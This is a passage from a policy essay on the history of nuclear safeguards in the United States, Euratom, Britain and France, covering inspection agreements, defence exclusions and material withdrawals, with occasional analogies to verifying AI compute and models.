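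### Unannounced visits at Portsmouth

The most demanding inspections took place at an enrichment plant that the Department of Energy was building at Portsmouth, Ohio. Unlike the older diffusion plants, it would use centrifuges. The United States put the plant on the list in July 1983, before any centrifuges had arrived, and the IAEA selected it the following month. Because the government owned the plant, the two sides agreed that the rule on treating companies equally did not apply, and the IAEA did not have to rotate its inspections to other facilities.

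Centrifuge plants are difficult to inspect because operators may be able to change the connections between the machines fairly quickly and switch to producing uranium for weapons. Inspectors therefore want to enter the cascade halls, where the machines run, without giving the operator time to prepare. The owners want to keep inspectors out because the machines' design is secret and would help anyone trying to build a weapons programme.

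The United States worked on this problem with Australia, Britain, Japan, the Netherlands and West Germany, and with inspectors from the IAEA and Euratom. Their solution was to allow a limited number of visits to the halls at short or no notice. Inspectors could look around and take radiation measurements to help show whether the plant was making only low-enriched uranium, without needing the design of the centrifuges.

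IAEA inspectors made unannounced visits to Portsmouth between August 1983 and July 1985. The agreement had always allowed some routine inspections, chosen at random, to take place without warning, but inspectors gave a week's notice before ordinary visits to a low-enriched fuel plant.

Two things limit what the Portsmouth visits proved. The plant had not begun regular operation, so inspectors never had to detect a change in a full set of running machines. The Department of Energy also cancelled the project in June 1985, removed the nuclear material in July and took the plant off the list.

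The other limit was that inspectors, however well they checked the plant, could not have followed its uranium to the next facility. All of the enriched uranium, and the depleted uranium left over, would have gone to American facilities that were not eligible for safeguards, according to *Approach to IAEA material-balance verification with intermittent inspection*.

An inspector of AI data centres would want to know what the machines were doing without seeing the developer's model, a problem similar to the one in the cascade halls. The Portsmouth case suggests that the two sides can bargain over how often inspectors come and what they may measure. It is much less useful for judging whether any measurement of AI would be as informative as the enrichment of uranium.

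### The list today

The number of eligible facilities has changed little since the mid-1980s, while the number under inspection has fallen.

| Date | Eligible facilities | Selected facilities |
|---|---|---|
| December 1980 | More than 200 | None yet |
| Mid-1985 | About 250 | 4 inspected, 4 reporting only |
| 2012 | About 265 licensed plants, plus government sites | 1 inspected, 4 reporting only |
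| 2020 | Close to 300 | 1 inspected, 4 reporting only |
| 2026 | 256 licensed plants, plus government sites | 4 licensed plants |

The one inspected facility is a Department of Energy plutonium vault at Savannah River in South Carolina, according to the NRC's answers to common questions about IAEA safeguards, last reviewed in 2020. The four facilities that only report are Framatome's plant at Richland, two other fuel plants, and the Urenco enrichment plant in New Mexico.

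The NRC's *Final Supporting Statement for Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations*, prepared in 2026 to renew the reporting rules, gives the most recent figures. The IAEA had selected four of the 256 licensed plants. The NRC expects a fifth within three years but does not name it. It asked the four reporting plants for comments on the rules and received none.

Their silence is understandable, since the work is modest. The NRC estimates that each selected plant spends 780 hours a year on the accounts, about two-fifths of a full-time job. At the NRC's own rate of $317 an hour, that time costs about $247,000 a year.

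Outsiders cannot easily check which plants are now eligible. The latest public version of the part of the list that covers licensed plants appears to be the NRC's *U.S. Facilities Eligible for IAEA Safeguards* (2018). The NRC still describes the 2019 update as awaiting approval on its page about the agreement.

### The national security exclusion in the Additional Protocol

The 1977 agreement covers material at selected plants. In June 1998 the United States signed an Additional Protocol that gives the IAEA information about much more of the civilian industry: uranium mines, factories that make nuclear equipment, and fuel-cycle research. About 30 NRC licensees report under the protocol.

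The protocol took more than ten years to come into force. The Senate consented in March 2004, on condition that the President certify that security preparations at exposed sites and rules for protecting sensitive activities would be in place. Congress passed the necessary law in December 2006, and the protocol took effect in January 2009.

According to the NRC's *International Safeguards* (2012), the agreement has the same text as the model for countries without nuclear weapons, except for a national security exclusion. The government may refuse to apply any provision that would give the IAEA access to activities of direct national security significance. It may also protect locations and information associated with those activities, so the exclusion extends well beyond weapons plants. For instance, it could cover a civilian research project because the project is housed at a weapons laboratory.

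Managed access is a milder form of protection. The inspectors come in, but the operator can cover a machine or keep them out of part of a room. The operator must then make a reasonable effort to let them get the data they need in some other way. For example, it might cover the inside of a process line and let inspectors measure the uranium at the end of it. Countries without nuclear weapons can also use managed access, to protect trade secrets among other things, but they do not have the exclusion.

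The protocol also adds only limited access. Inspectors can visit all the buildings on a site at short notice only if the IAEA has selected a facility there from the list. At most American plants, they can request access only to the specific places and activities that the government has declared.

The second limit is that inspectors may collect dust samples in the United States only where the government has specifically authorised it (NRC, *Regulatory Changes to Implement the Additional Protocol to the US/IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, 2008).

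DTIRP's *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, a summary from a Pentagon programme that prepares sites for treaty inspections, says the primary security concern is the loss of classified and proprietary information to inspectors. This concern is reasonable at a weapons site, but the IAEA cannot test whether a particular use of the exclusion is justified without seeing what the exclusion protects.

The United States accepts full safeguards in one part of its territory. A separate 1989 agreement, linked to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons from Latin America, allows the IAEA to safeguard all nuclear material in peaceful activities in Puerto Rico, the US Virgin Islands and a few smaller possessions, including the naval station at Guantanamo Bay. The agreement has no list of eligible facilities. It places little burden on the United States, because only about six licensees there have anything to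 report and the US weapons industry is elsewhere.

### Whether the inspections are only symbolic

Wolf saw the weakness of the arrangement in 1981 at Richland, where the government's Hanford site was producing plutonium for American warheads near the Exxon plant. The United States had an open weapons programme, so it had no need to divert reactor fuel to a secret one. Inspecting the Exxon plant took up time that inspectors could have spent in countries where diversion would matter.

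The IAEA's own choices support this criticism. Between 1990 and 1993 it selected no American facilities because it was short of money, according to DTIRP. Inspections resumed in 1994, with the United States reimbursing the cost, and soon concentrated on surplus material from the weapons programme. If the IAEA had thought American civilian plants were a proliferation risk, it would not have waited for the United States to pay for inspections.

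Defenders of the inspections argue first that they let the IAEA test its methods in advanced plants with cooperative owners. Their case has never relied on catching the United States in a violation. Case and Sanders report in *Technology Development for the US/DOE CRWMS* that the IAEA generally selected American facilities where it could try new techniques. At Richland, inspectors used the neutron detector for fuel assemblies and a better device for weighing uranium cylinders in place. They also learned to check a year's stock without holding up production.

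Inspectors could use these improvements in countries where the results mattered more. But Houck says that because of the same-procedures rule, officials had to keep the inspections from turning into a research project.

The other argument is that the inspections share the commercial burden, and the early record supports this fairly well. The NRC counts 13 licensed facilities that the IAEA inspected between 1980 and 2005, including five low-enriched fuel plants and six power reactors. Houck also lists five such fuel plants in 1985, so each company was probably inspected. The first three rounds of selection also included six power reactors, which suggests that no American power reactor has had routine IAEA inspections since the late 1980s.

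That sharing has since lapsed. The NRC lists no inspections of licensed plants after 2005, apart from any short visits under the Additional Protocol. A fuel manufacturer in Germany or Japan keeps accounts similar to those kept by the plant at Richland and must admit inspectors to check them.

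## The defence exclusion in the Euratom Treaty

The American agreement covers only the plants that the government lists. By contrast, the European Commission applies the safeguards of the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) to nuclear material everywhere in the member states until the material reaches a particular stage of defence work. The six founders (France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg) agreed on this boundary in 1957, when France was preparing to build a bomb and West Germany had promised not to.

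### The bargaining of 1955–57

In June 1955 the six foreign ministers set up a committee under Paul-Henri Spaak of Belgium to plan a common market and an atomic energy community. Jean Monnet, who had just stepped down as head of the European Coal and Steel Community, was the keenest promoter of the atomic project. In January 1956 his Action Committee, a group of party and trade union leaders from the six countries, called for a community limited to peaceful uses. Any military use would then have been a violation, so inspectors would have had one simple rule to enforce in every country.

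The French government would not accept that rule. According to Deschamps in *Euratom and France's military plans*, the French Atomic Energy Commission came to support Euratom largely for financial reasons. France needed enriched uranium, which the United States sold only in small amounts, at a high price and at enrichment levels too low for weapons. If the six countries shared the cost of power stations and an enrichment plant, France could spend more on its military programme, but the bargain was worthwhile for France only if Euratom did not interfere with that programme.

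West Germany, which had given up nuclear weapons in the Paris agreements of October 1954, saw the French demand as discrimination between members. German officials also feared that France would use military secrecy as an excuse to avoid inspections and data exchanges, and that its partners would indirectly help French weapons research.

Spaak proposed a moratorium of several years on making nuclear weapons. French leaders interpreted it very narrowly and warned that the National Assembly would never ratify a treaty that ruled out a bomb. Guy Mollet had belonged to Monnet's Action Committee, but he took a different line after becoming prime minister in 1956. He instructed French negotiators that Euratom must not stand in the way of a decision to build nuclear weapons, according to the Wilson Center's archive notes to Couve de Murville's *Reflections on France's isolated pursuit of the constitution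 of an autonomous "deterrent"* (1960).

The Suez Crisis of 1956 helped settle the dispute. Deschamps writes that the diplomatic humiliation convinced France that it needed a bomb as soon as possible. The crisis also disrupted oil supplies, which made European cooperation on energy more attractive. According to CVCE's *The failure of Euratom*, France then made concessions on the common market and Germany became more accommodating about Euratom. In January 1957 Chancellor Konrad Adenauer accepted that Euratom would not supervise fissile material in facilities involved in a member's national defence.

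The six governments signed the treaty on 25 March 1957 without a moratorium, and France exploded its first nuclear bomb in February 1960. Adenauer gave way on military exemptions because he wanted the common market and France would not compromise, not because he had come to think the exemptions were good for safeguards.

### What Articles 77 and 84 require

The wording the governments agreed on is narrower than Adenauer's concession because it exempts material at certain stages rather than whole facilities. It is still in force and appears in the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016).

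Article 77 requires the Commission to satisfy itself that nuclear materials "are not diverted from their intended uses as declared by the users". The user therefore sets the standard that the inspector applies. A company that sends plutonium to a weapons factory has diverted it if the company declared it as power-station fuel, but not if the company declared the factory as the destination.

The first paragraph of Article 84 bars the Commission from discriminating between materials by their intended use, so a military purpose does not by itself exempt plutonium from safeguards. The second paragraph limits inspectors' powers to the aims of the safeguards chapter.

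The third paragraph contains the defence exclusion. Safeguards may not extend to materials that are intended to meet defence requirements and are either:

- in the course of being specially processed for that purpose, or
- already processed in this way and placed or stored in a military establishment under an operational plan.

Plutonium that a government has merely set aside for weapons meets neither condition. On a strict reading, a finished weapon component that is still in the factory doesn't meet them either.

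The treaty's exclusion for "defence requirements" covers submarine fuel as well as warheads, and it is not reserved for countries with nuclear weapons. In 1957 West Germany had the same right to the exclusion as France, although a promise it had made in 1954 prevented it from using that right to build a bomb.

Where the defence exclusion does not apply, the Commission's inspectors have much stronger powers than the IAEA has in the United States. They have access at all times to the places, data and people they need. The Commission has to consult a government only before an inspector's first assignment in that country. If someone opposes an inspection, the Commission can ask the President of the Court of Justice for an order, and the President must decide within three days. In urgent cases the Commission can issue the order itself and seek the President's approval afterwards. Its penalties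 for companies range from a warning to taking away their nuclear material.

Article 77 also requires the Commission to enforce promises to outside suppliers. If a country sells uranium to Euratom on condition that the uranium stays in peaceful use, the Commission has to check that the condition is met. The purchase agreement then rules out a military use that the treaty alone would have allowed.

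### Whether the drafters concealed the treaty's purpose

In *Crafting the Nuclear World Order (1950-1975)*, the sociologist Grégoire Mallard (2010) calls Euratom's test "control of conformity", because inspectors check whether the actual use conforms to the declared one. He contrasts it with the "control of finality" that American inspectors applied to exports, which meant checking that the final use was not military.

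Mallard argues that the drafters of the Euratom Treaty wanted a European nuclear force under joint control and hid this from outsiders. Historians often describe the treaty's aim as nearly the opposite, to prevent a French or German bomb. Mallard calls the arrangements opaque because the negotiators agreed among themselves on a meaning that they kept from the public. He distinguishes this from ambiguity, where negotiators can't agree and put the question off.

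His evidence comes partly from archives that opened in the 1990s. France and West Germany signed a secret agreement on military cooperation in February 1957, a month before the Euratom Treaty, and Italy joined that November. The three countries planned to work together on enriched uranium. Also in February 1957, Monnet's representatives presented Euratom to American senators as a civilian programme based on American reactors, without explaining that its inspectors would accept a declared military use.

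Mallard finds the same technique in the clauses on ownership, which are a weaker barrier to weapons than they sound. Euratom formally owns the special fissile material under its safeguards, but companies and governments keep the right to use it, and Euratom can reclaim it only if they break the rules.

The evidence for secret military cooperation is strong, but it is less clear that it explains the treaty. According to Deschamps, France's National Defence Committee ruled out a European nuclear force in the spring of 1955. German negotiators spent much of the next two years objecting to the French demands, which would be odd if both governments had wanted the same thing from the start. The cooperation was also short-lived, because Charles de Gaulle stopped the joint nuclear work soon after he returned to power in June 1958.

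Mallard also argues that the Americans lost what the French called a "right of pursuit". On his account, material that the United States had sold to Germany for peaceful purposes could then go to France and be used in a warhead. Article 77 makes this doubtful, since it obliges the Commission to enforce the supplier's conditions. American law at the time also required buyers under civilian nuclear agreements to guarantee not to use the material for any military purpose.

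His description of the inspectors' task is nonetheless accurate, whether or not there was a secret plan. Anyone who read Articles 77 and 84 together in 1957 could have seen that Euratom would check declarations but not forbid weapons.

### One batch of plutonium, from the reprocessing plant to the weapons store

Suppose a civilian reprocessing plant in France separates 20 kg of plutonium, or two and a half significant quantities, from the spent fuel of power reactors. The operator has already declared the plant's design, and the Commission has approved the chemical process. The plutonium goes into sealed cans as oxide powder. The operator weighs it, enters it in the accounts and reports it to the Commission, whose inspectors can measure the cans and check the records.

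The government then decides to use the 20 kg in weapons. Under Article 84 alone, safeguards would still apply until special processing began. But the Commission's regulations stop applying once France has "assigned" the material to defence.

| Stage | Under Article 84 alone | Under the Commission's regulations |
|---|---|---|
| The cans are in the civilian store | Inspected | Inspected |
| France assigns the plutonium to defence, but the cans have not moved | Inspected | Outside |
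| A convoy takes the cans to a weapons plant | Inspected | Outside |
| Workers turn the powder into metal and shape it | Outside | Outside |
| The finished component waits at the plant | Arguably inspected | Outside |
| A military store holds it under an operational plan | Outside | Outside |
| France returns the plutonium to a civilian plant | Inspected | Inspected from receipt |

The treaty does not define special processing. In the table, it is assumed to begin when workers turn the powder into metal, because French power reactors use oxide fuel and do not need plutonium metal. A government could argue that it begins earlier, for example when workers purify the powder.

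The operator of the civilian store has to account for the 20 kg when the material leaves. The current reporting forms include a code for a "shipment to non-safeguarded activity" and another for material coming back. The operator enters the weight in grams, and the Commission deducts it from the store's book stock.

Inspectors can check that the 20 kg has left the store, but they can't follow it to the weapons plant. They can't do so under a voluntary offer agreement either. If someone stole 2 kg on the way to the plant, the civilian accounts would still balance.

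### The rules for plants that do both kinds of work

The regulations also have to deal with plants where civilian and defence material share the same buildings. The basic scheme dates from the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) No 3227/76* (1976) and has survived two replacements:

- Plants, parts of plants and materials that the state has assigned to defence are outside the regulation.
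- For plants and materials that it may assign to defence later, the Commission and the state agree how far the regulation applies.
- If a plant switches between civilian and defence work at different times, the operator must declare its design. The Commission sets plant-specific rules on matters such as where to measure material and when to count the stock.
- If a plant does both at once, the same duties apply, with exceptions for reasons of national security.

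In the last two cases, the normal rules on accounts and reports cover all the civilian material in the plant. For example, if a plant processed civilian plutonium until June and defence plutonium from July, the operator would have to account for the civilian plutonium that came in, went out and remained in the pipes, but not for the defence plutonium.

A plant that handles civilian and defence material at the same time is harder to inspect. The state can close some areas to inspectors, and material might pass between the civilian and defence sides. Inspectors would then depend heavily on measuring these transfers. The regulations do not specify how much access inspectors must have to do this, so their access depends on the terms the Commission can get for each plant.

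*Commission Regulation (Euratom) No 302/2005 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2005) kept this scheme for France and Britain. It also exempted them from some duties connected with the Additional Protocol, including describing whole nuclear sites and giving advance notice of waste processing.

The 1976 regulation required operators to record the intended use of their material, which is the central idea of Article 77, and to report it when a batch arrived. The 2005 accounting rules also dropped this requirement, though they require operators to report the material's quantity, composition, location and supplier's conditions. Inspectors now have to infer the declared use mainly from the plant's purpose and where the material goes next. This works well enough for fuel in a power station, but less well for plutonium in a store, which might go to a fuel plant or a weapons plant.

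The current rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025). They have applied since 6 July 2025, according to the European Commission (2025), although the new reporting forms do not take effect until October 2028. Britain has left Euratom, so the chapter on defence now covers only France. The main changes in that chapter are:

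- The procedures that France and the Commission agree for plants and material that may go to defence must now cover decommissioning.
- Those procedures must leave inspectors able to apply safeguards to civilian material.
- In individual cases, France and the Commission can agree that inspectors will see specific records instead of the usual shipping documents.
- The rule for plants that handle civilian and defence material at the same time now lists storage among their activities.

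The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2023)793* (2023) attributes the changes on decommissioning and shipping documents to experience in applying safeguards. Decommissioning matters because workers taking a plant apart find plutonium that has collected in its pipes and equipment over the years. If the plant has done both civilian and defence work, someone has to decide whether that plutonium belongs in the civilian or the defence account. The change on shipping documents helps France because a delivery note may show where defence material came from or where it is going.

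France has a strong position in all these negotiations because the special procedures need its agreement and the regulation provides no way to settle a dispute over them. There is also no test of whether France needs to assign a particular plant or batch to defence. The Commission can refuse procedures that would prevent it from checking civilian material, but it cannot treat a military plant as civilian in order to inspect it.

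The regulations also restore the inequality that West Germany resisted in the 1950s. The treaty's exclusion is open to every member, but since 1976 the regulations have made special arrangements for defence work only in countries with nuclear weapons. By then the other members had signed a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA.

### The Jason reactor and HMS Tireless

Besides safeguards, the Euratom Treaty has chapters on research, supply and protection from radiation. It does not state whether these other chapters apply to military reactors, and the Commission took Britain to the European Court of Justice twice over this question.

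The Ministry of Defence used Jason, a small reactor at the Royal Naval College in Greenwich, London, for training and research connected with its nuclear submarines. Britain shut it down in 1996 and then dismantled it. Article 37 of the treaty requires member states to give the Commission general data on any plan for disposing of radioactive waste, so that it can judge whether the waste might contaminate another member state. Britain did not supply the data for Jason, and the Commission sued.

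In that case, *Commission v United Kingdom* (C-61/03), the Commission argued that Article 37 covers any disposal plan, whatever the reactor was for, because people need the same protection from military radioactive waste as from civilian waste. It added that the drafters had written a defence exclusion into the safeguards chapter and would have put one into Article 37 if they had wanted it. Britain, supported by France, replied that the whole treaty was about civilian nuclear energy.

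The Court ruled for Britain on 12 April 2005. It noted that the treaty gives the Commission extensive powers, and that applying them to military installations and research could harm a country's essential defence interests. The treaty has no general clause on how member states may protect those interests. The Commission had inferred that military waste was covered because Article 37 made no exception for it, but the Court concluded from the lack of a general exception that military activities were outside the treaty.

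The other case concerned HMS Tireless, a British nuclear-powered submarine that developed a leak in its reactor's cooling system in May 2000. It went to Gibraltar for repairs and stayed for almost a year. A 1989 Euratom directive required governments to tell people who might be affected by a radiological emergency what protective measures to expect. The Commission argued that Britain had not properly informed the people of Gibraltar. On 9 March 2006, the Court followed the Jason ruling and dismissed the case (C-65/04), holding that the directive was based on the Euratom Treaty and so could not apply to a military reactor either.

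The defence exclusion still allows the Community to protect people near a naval reactor. In the Jason judgment, the Court stressed that protecting health from military uses of nuclear energy was still vital, and that the Community could legislate for it under its other main treaty. But the Commission could no longer use the existing Euratom rules for this, and new ones would need the member states' support.

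The rulings widened the defence exclusion in two ways. The Court exempted military activities from every chapter of the treaty, whereas Article 84 exempts only certain material from safeguards. The exemption also no longer depends on the stage of processing. Jason's fuel was not being made into a weapon, and the dispute was about waste from dismantling the reactor.

The Court's interpretation is hard to reconcile with the wording of Article 84. If the whole treaty covered only civilian uses, the drafters would hardly have needed to exclude defence material from one chapter, or to forbid discrimination based on a material's intended use. The best argument for the ruling is that France had insisted for two years that Euratom must not interfere with its weapons programme, and would not have knowingly given the Commission powers over its military reactors. On that view, Article 84 marks the point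 at which civilian material leaves the treaty's scope.

Neither case was about safeguards, so the Court did not have to decide what inspectors may do with plutonium that a government has set aside for weapons but not yet processed. The Commission seems to have accepted the narrower view of its role. Its 2023 memorandum describes Article 77 as protecting "civil nuclear materials", although the article does not contain the word "civil".

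### Who gains from the boundary

France gained the most. It got the common market, its partners' support for civilian nuclear energy and the freedom to build nuclear weapons. In return, it reports its civilian nuclear material to the Commission, and those reports can reveal how much of the material goes to defence. A government that wants to hide that amount can avoid the civilian industry and make its plutonium in military reactors, so that the plutonium is outside the regulations from the start.

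France also gained a way to watch West Germany. In March 1960 the foreign minister, Couve de Murville, wrote to Prime Minister Michel Debré to warn against treaty changes that would remove Euratom's controls on uranium and thorium. Without them, France would have had to either give up enforcing Germany's promise not to build a bomb or support similar controls through the Western European Union, a defence alliance. The alliance's controls could have interfered with France's own weapons programme. He valued Euratom because its inspections could expose a German bomb programme without obstructing the French one.

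West Germany's gains were mainly economic. Besides the common market, it got Commission inspections of French civilian plants as well as German ones. A German fuel manufacturer therefore had less reason to complain of unfair competition from France than from the United States, where IAEA inspections did not begin until the 1980s. West Germany got no way to keep French civilian plutonium out of weapons.

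The boundary has some value for other governments too. If France needed civilian plutonium for weapons, it would have to transfer the material openly or break the rules, and the Commission would have a record of the amount. Under the American agreement, the IAEA would not normally see such a transfer at a plant it had not selected. Euratom can see unexplained gaps more easily because it starts by covering nearly all civilian material.

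Article 84 would give outsiders more assurance if the Commission applied it as written. Inspectors could then follow material until a step they can recognise, such as turning plutonium powder into metal. The regulations instead start the exemption when a government assigns material to defence, a decision that inspectors have no independent way to check.

A similar boundary would work poorly for AI models. When 20 kg of plutonium goes to a weapons plant, the civilian store has 20 kg less. A developer can give a defence ministry a copy of a model and keep the original, so inspectors would find nothing missing. The ministry might also use the model unchanged, in which case no processing step would mark the point where it became military. The EU's AI Act instead excludes military systems by their purpose. Computing hardware is more like plutonium, because a chip that moves to a military data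 centre is no longer in the civilian one. Inspectors could count the chips that left, but that would not show how much civilian work the military data centre was using.

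## Britain and France under two inspectorates

From around 1980, Britain and France each had two sets of outside inspectors in their civilian nuclear industries. The European Commission's inspectors covered nearly all the civilian material, and the IAEA chose a few plants to inspect. Britain left Euratom in 2020, so the IAEA is now its only outside inspectorate. France still has both, but it is preparing to use a civilian power station to make tritium, a gas used in nuclear weapons, which neither inspectorate would count.

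### Two agreements with opposite starting points

Britain and France each signed a three-party agreement with Euratom and the IAEA. Britain's came into force on 14 August 1978 and was the first voluntary offer agreement by a nuclear-weapon state, as *BREXATOM* (2019) notes. France's followed in September 1981.

The British agreement covered all civilian plants except those the government excluded for national security. The French agreement, according to von Baeckmann, covers only the nuclear material that France designates. If each country had built a new civilian plutonium store in 1985, the British agreement would have covered the British store unless the government excluded it for national security reasons. The IAEA could not have inspected the French store until France chose to offer it, and France would not have needed a reason for waiting. The Commission's inspectors could have entered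 either store.

France was not a party to the NPT at the time (it joined in 1992), but its agreement has the same kind of stated purpose as the others, which is to encourage more countries to accept safeguards.

Both agreements are firmer than the American one in one respect, because they give the IAEA an obligation, as well as a right, to ensure that safeguards are applied. The obligation has not led to many inspections, because the IAEA still chooses only a few plants. In 1986 it inspected three in Britain and one in France.

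The British selection has hardly grown since. In 2025 the IAEA made 31 inspections at four facilities on two sites, according to the *Safeguards Annual Report 2025* from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses and inspects civilian nuclear sites in Britain. The ONR does not name the sites, but they are almost certainly Sellafield in north-west England, where Britain keeps its plutonium, and Capenhurst, where the company Urenco enriches uranium. In France, the IAEA's selection for 2020 included an enrichment plant and a fuel fabrication plant, according to the Hiroshima for Peace list.

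Euratom safeguards covered much more of Britain's civilian plutonium than IAEA inspections did. In *Progress on Plutonium*, the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, which owns Sellafield, expected to hold around 140 tonnes of separated civilian plutonium, or 17,500 significant quantities, when reprocessing ended. In 2018 the IAEA had about 87 tonnes of plutonium outside spent fuel under safeguards across all five nuclear-weapon states. So at least roughly 50 tonnes of the British plutonium must have been in places the IAEA did not inspect, while Euratom safeguards covered the whole stock.

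### How Britain takes material out

The British government decides what material to withdraw from safeguards. The current rules are in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (2018), which replaced the three-party agreement. Article 14 requires Britain to give the IAEA advance notice of a withdrawal, but it sets no minimum notice period, does not limit the amount or type of material, and does not require the IAEA's approval.

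Britain can also take a whole facility, or part of one, off the list at any time. Here too it must give advance notice.

Unlike the United States, Britain needs a national security reason for a withdrawal. This restriction is weak because no outside body judges the reason. Von Baeckmann described the exclusion more narrowly, but the 2018 text keeps the loose wording of the 1967 offer, which could probably cover most defence purposes.

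For years the government also kept the record of withdrawals secret. In 1990 a member of Parliament asked how often Britain had withdrawn material, what kind it was, and why. The minister replied that the IAEA and Euratom received these details "on a strictly confidential basis", according to Hansard (1990), the official record of Parliament.

By January 1994, ministers were willing to give totals. Hansard for that month records 571 notifications since May 1979, or about 39 a year. Most covered either civilian material that went to Ministry of Defence sites for processing and later came back under safeguards, or material that the Ministry kept, such as depleted uranium for shielding or small samples for research.

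A month later the government added that 70 notifications had involved plutonium (Hansard, 1994). Some were for samples. The rest were for temporary exchanges of plutonium between the civilian and defence sides, with no net transfer out of safeguards.

That assurance covers the plutonium's weight but not its quality. Plutonium from fuel that has spent only a short time in a reactor is better for weapons than plutonium from ordinary power station fuel. If a defence site had received 10 kg of the better material and returned 10 kg of the worse, the accounts would have shown no net transfer. The ministers' answers do not rule out such an exchange, though they are not evidence that Britain made one.

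### The promise of 1998

The government changed its policy in the Strategic Defence Review of July 1998. It explained the change to other countries in a statement that the IAEA circulated as *Communication Received From the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (1998). Britain would keep its legal right to withdraw material but would withdraw only small quantities unsuitable for nuclear explosives. It would publish information on the withdrawals and use none of the material in weapons.

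When asked whether the public would learn of withdrawals before they happened, the Defence Secretary, George Robertson, said no and promised to publish annual figures afterwards (Hansard, 1998).

The government gave up little by making the promise because it had already almost stopped withdrawing material. By July 1998 it had made 591 notifications in total (Hansard, 1998), only 20 more than by January 1994. It also had no obvious reason to take civilian plutonium, since it held 7.6 tonnes of defence plutonium outside safeguards and declared 4.4 tonnes of it surplus to defence needs.

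In July 2000 the government put a paper on the earlier withdrawals in the House of Commons Library, broken down by year, material, quantity and reason, according to Hansard (2000). Annual lists have followed. These are the entries for four recent years, from ONR's *Withdrawals for 2021*, *Withdrawals for 2023*, *Withdrawals for 2024* and *Withdrawals for 2025*:

| Year | Notifications involving depleted uranium | Weight of depleted uranium | Other material withdrawn |
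|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 34 | 555.8 kg | Includes milligrams of highly enriched uranium |
| 2023 | 29 | 472.5 kg | Milligrams of uranium, plutonium and thorium |
| 2024 | 33 | 586 kg | Less than 25 mg in total |
| 2025 | 26 | 408 kg | 5 g of uranium; under 1 mg of plutonium and other material |

The depleted uranium is in heavy containers that shield people from radiation. Defence sites borrow the containers while replacing spent radioactive sources and then return them. The same container could therefore be counted more than once, so adding up the annual figures could overstate the amount. If the depleted uranium was 0.3% uranium-235, the 408 kg withdrawn in 2025 contained only about 1 kg of uranium-235, compared with the 75 kg that makes up a significant quantity.

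The other withdrawals are samples for analysis and calibrating instruments. ONR explains that no facility outside safeguards has material in such small amounts, so defence sites get it from civilian organisations. According to Hansard (2000), suppliers in the late 1990s included the National Physical Laboratory and the research centre at Harwell, and recipients included the weapons establishment at Aldermaston and the naval base at Devonport.

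The published record is consistent with the promise, but it comes from the British authorities, and the IAEA does not publish the notices it receives. According to the IAEA's statement for 2023, Britain withdrew nothing from its *selected* facilities that year, while ONR lists 34 notifications. Both can be right, because the IAEA was referring to a handful of large plants and the material presumably came from elsewhere. Readers therefore cannot use the IAEA's public conclusion to confirm the British list.

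### Leaving Euratom

Britain decided to leave Euratom along with the European Union. The Commission's inspectors would lose their legal powers in Britain, and the three-party agreement with the IAEA would no longer work because one party was leaving.

Parliament passed the Nuclear Safeguards Act in 2018 to let ministers set up a national system. On 7 June that year, Britain signed a new voluntary offer agreement and a new Additional Protocol with the IAEA, according to the UK government's *Nuclear Safeguards* (2018). Euratom's rules applied until the end of 2020, when the new agreements took effect and ONR took over.

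British companies now report to ONR much as they reported to the Commission. ONR receives accounts for 67 material balance areas, the zones in which operators measure stocks and transfers. It also regulates more than 130 small holders of nuclear material, mostly universities, research centres and small businesses. In 2025 it sent the IAEA more than a thousand reports containing about half a million lines of data.

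ONR made 20 safeguards inspections in the country that year. It rated 18 of them green and asked for improvements after the other two. The IAEA made more visits to its four facilities than ONR made to all of Britain's nuclear sites.

IAEA inspectors measure material themselves, whereas ONR describes its own inspections as checks that an operator's records, design information, stocktaking and control systems are sound. ONR also assesses every accounting report. Checking an operator's systems is a sensible way to regulate a company that has no wish to lose plutonium, but it is less useful against a government that wants to move material secretly.

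### What outside scrutiny Britain lost

Before 2021 an outside body could enter any civilian nuclear plant in Britain, measure the nuclear material there and punish the company if its records were wrong. No outside body can do this now. The IAEA can make routine measurements only at the plants it has selected, and ONR, though independent of ministers in its daily work, is part of the British state, which has nuclear weapons.

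Suppose the British government decided to move 20 kg of civilian plutonium to Aldermaston from a store the IAEA had not selected for inspection. Under the agreement, it would have to notify the IAEA in advance, as it did before Brexit. If it had failed to do so then, Euratom's inspectors might have found the shortage at the next stocktaking. Today, discovery would depend on ONR, or on the IAEA noticing something odd in the British accounts.

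Those accounts are still useful. Britain gives the IAEA reports and design information for all the facilities it offers, whereas in the United States only a few selected plants report. But ONR says that the records held at British sites do not always match the reports it sends to the IAEA. It attributes the differences to translating domestic reports into the IAEA's format and is helping the agency understand them. These differences make it harder to spot a discrepancy with another cause.

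Other countries also know something about the stock. Britain reports to the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan and Euratom on material it received under its nuclear cooperation agreements with them. About 23 tonnes of the plutonium in the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority's estimate belongs to foreign owners, largely Japanese electricity companies, which would want to know if any disappeared. Neither the reports nor the ownership gives anyone a general right to inspect.

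The IAEA could recover some of the lost coverage by selecting more plants, and upcoming work at Sellafield gives it a practical reason to do so. Sellafield will begin moving cans of plutonium from their present stores, repackaging or treating them, and putting them in a newer building, the Sellafield Product and Residue Store. Unless the IAEA inspects that building too, plutonium could drop out of its inspections by moving within the same site. Britain and the IAEA have agreed that inspections there will begin when the treatment plant starts up in 2028. The aim is to keep the present amount of plutonium under IAEA safeguards, not to extend them to the rest.

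Leaving Euratom probably did not make a British diversion much more likely, because the government has ample defence plutonium and a record of reporting even milligrams. But the departure removed the body that could have noticed if either of those things changed.

### How France separates its two stocks

In France, the Atomic Energy Commission (CEA) has supplied both the military and civilian nuclear programmes from the start. It developed the bomb and owned all the fuel in the reactors of EDF, the national electricity company. According to Energethique, the CEA gave up this exclusive ownership when France began building nuclear power stations in large numbers in the 1970s. In 1975 the government set up an interministerial committee to coordinate security for civilian nuclear material and plants.

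The CEA still does both kinds of work. Its military division supplies plutonium, highly enriched uranium and tritium for weapons, as its representatives told a committee of the Assemblée nationale in 2021. The division took over this work in 1995.

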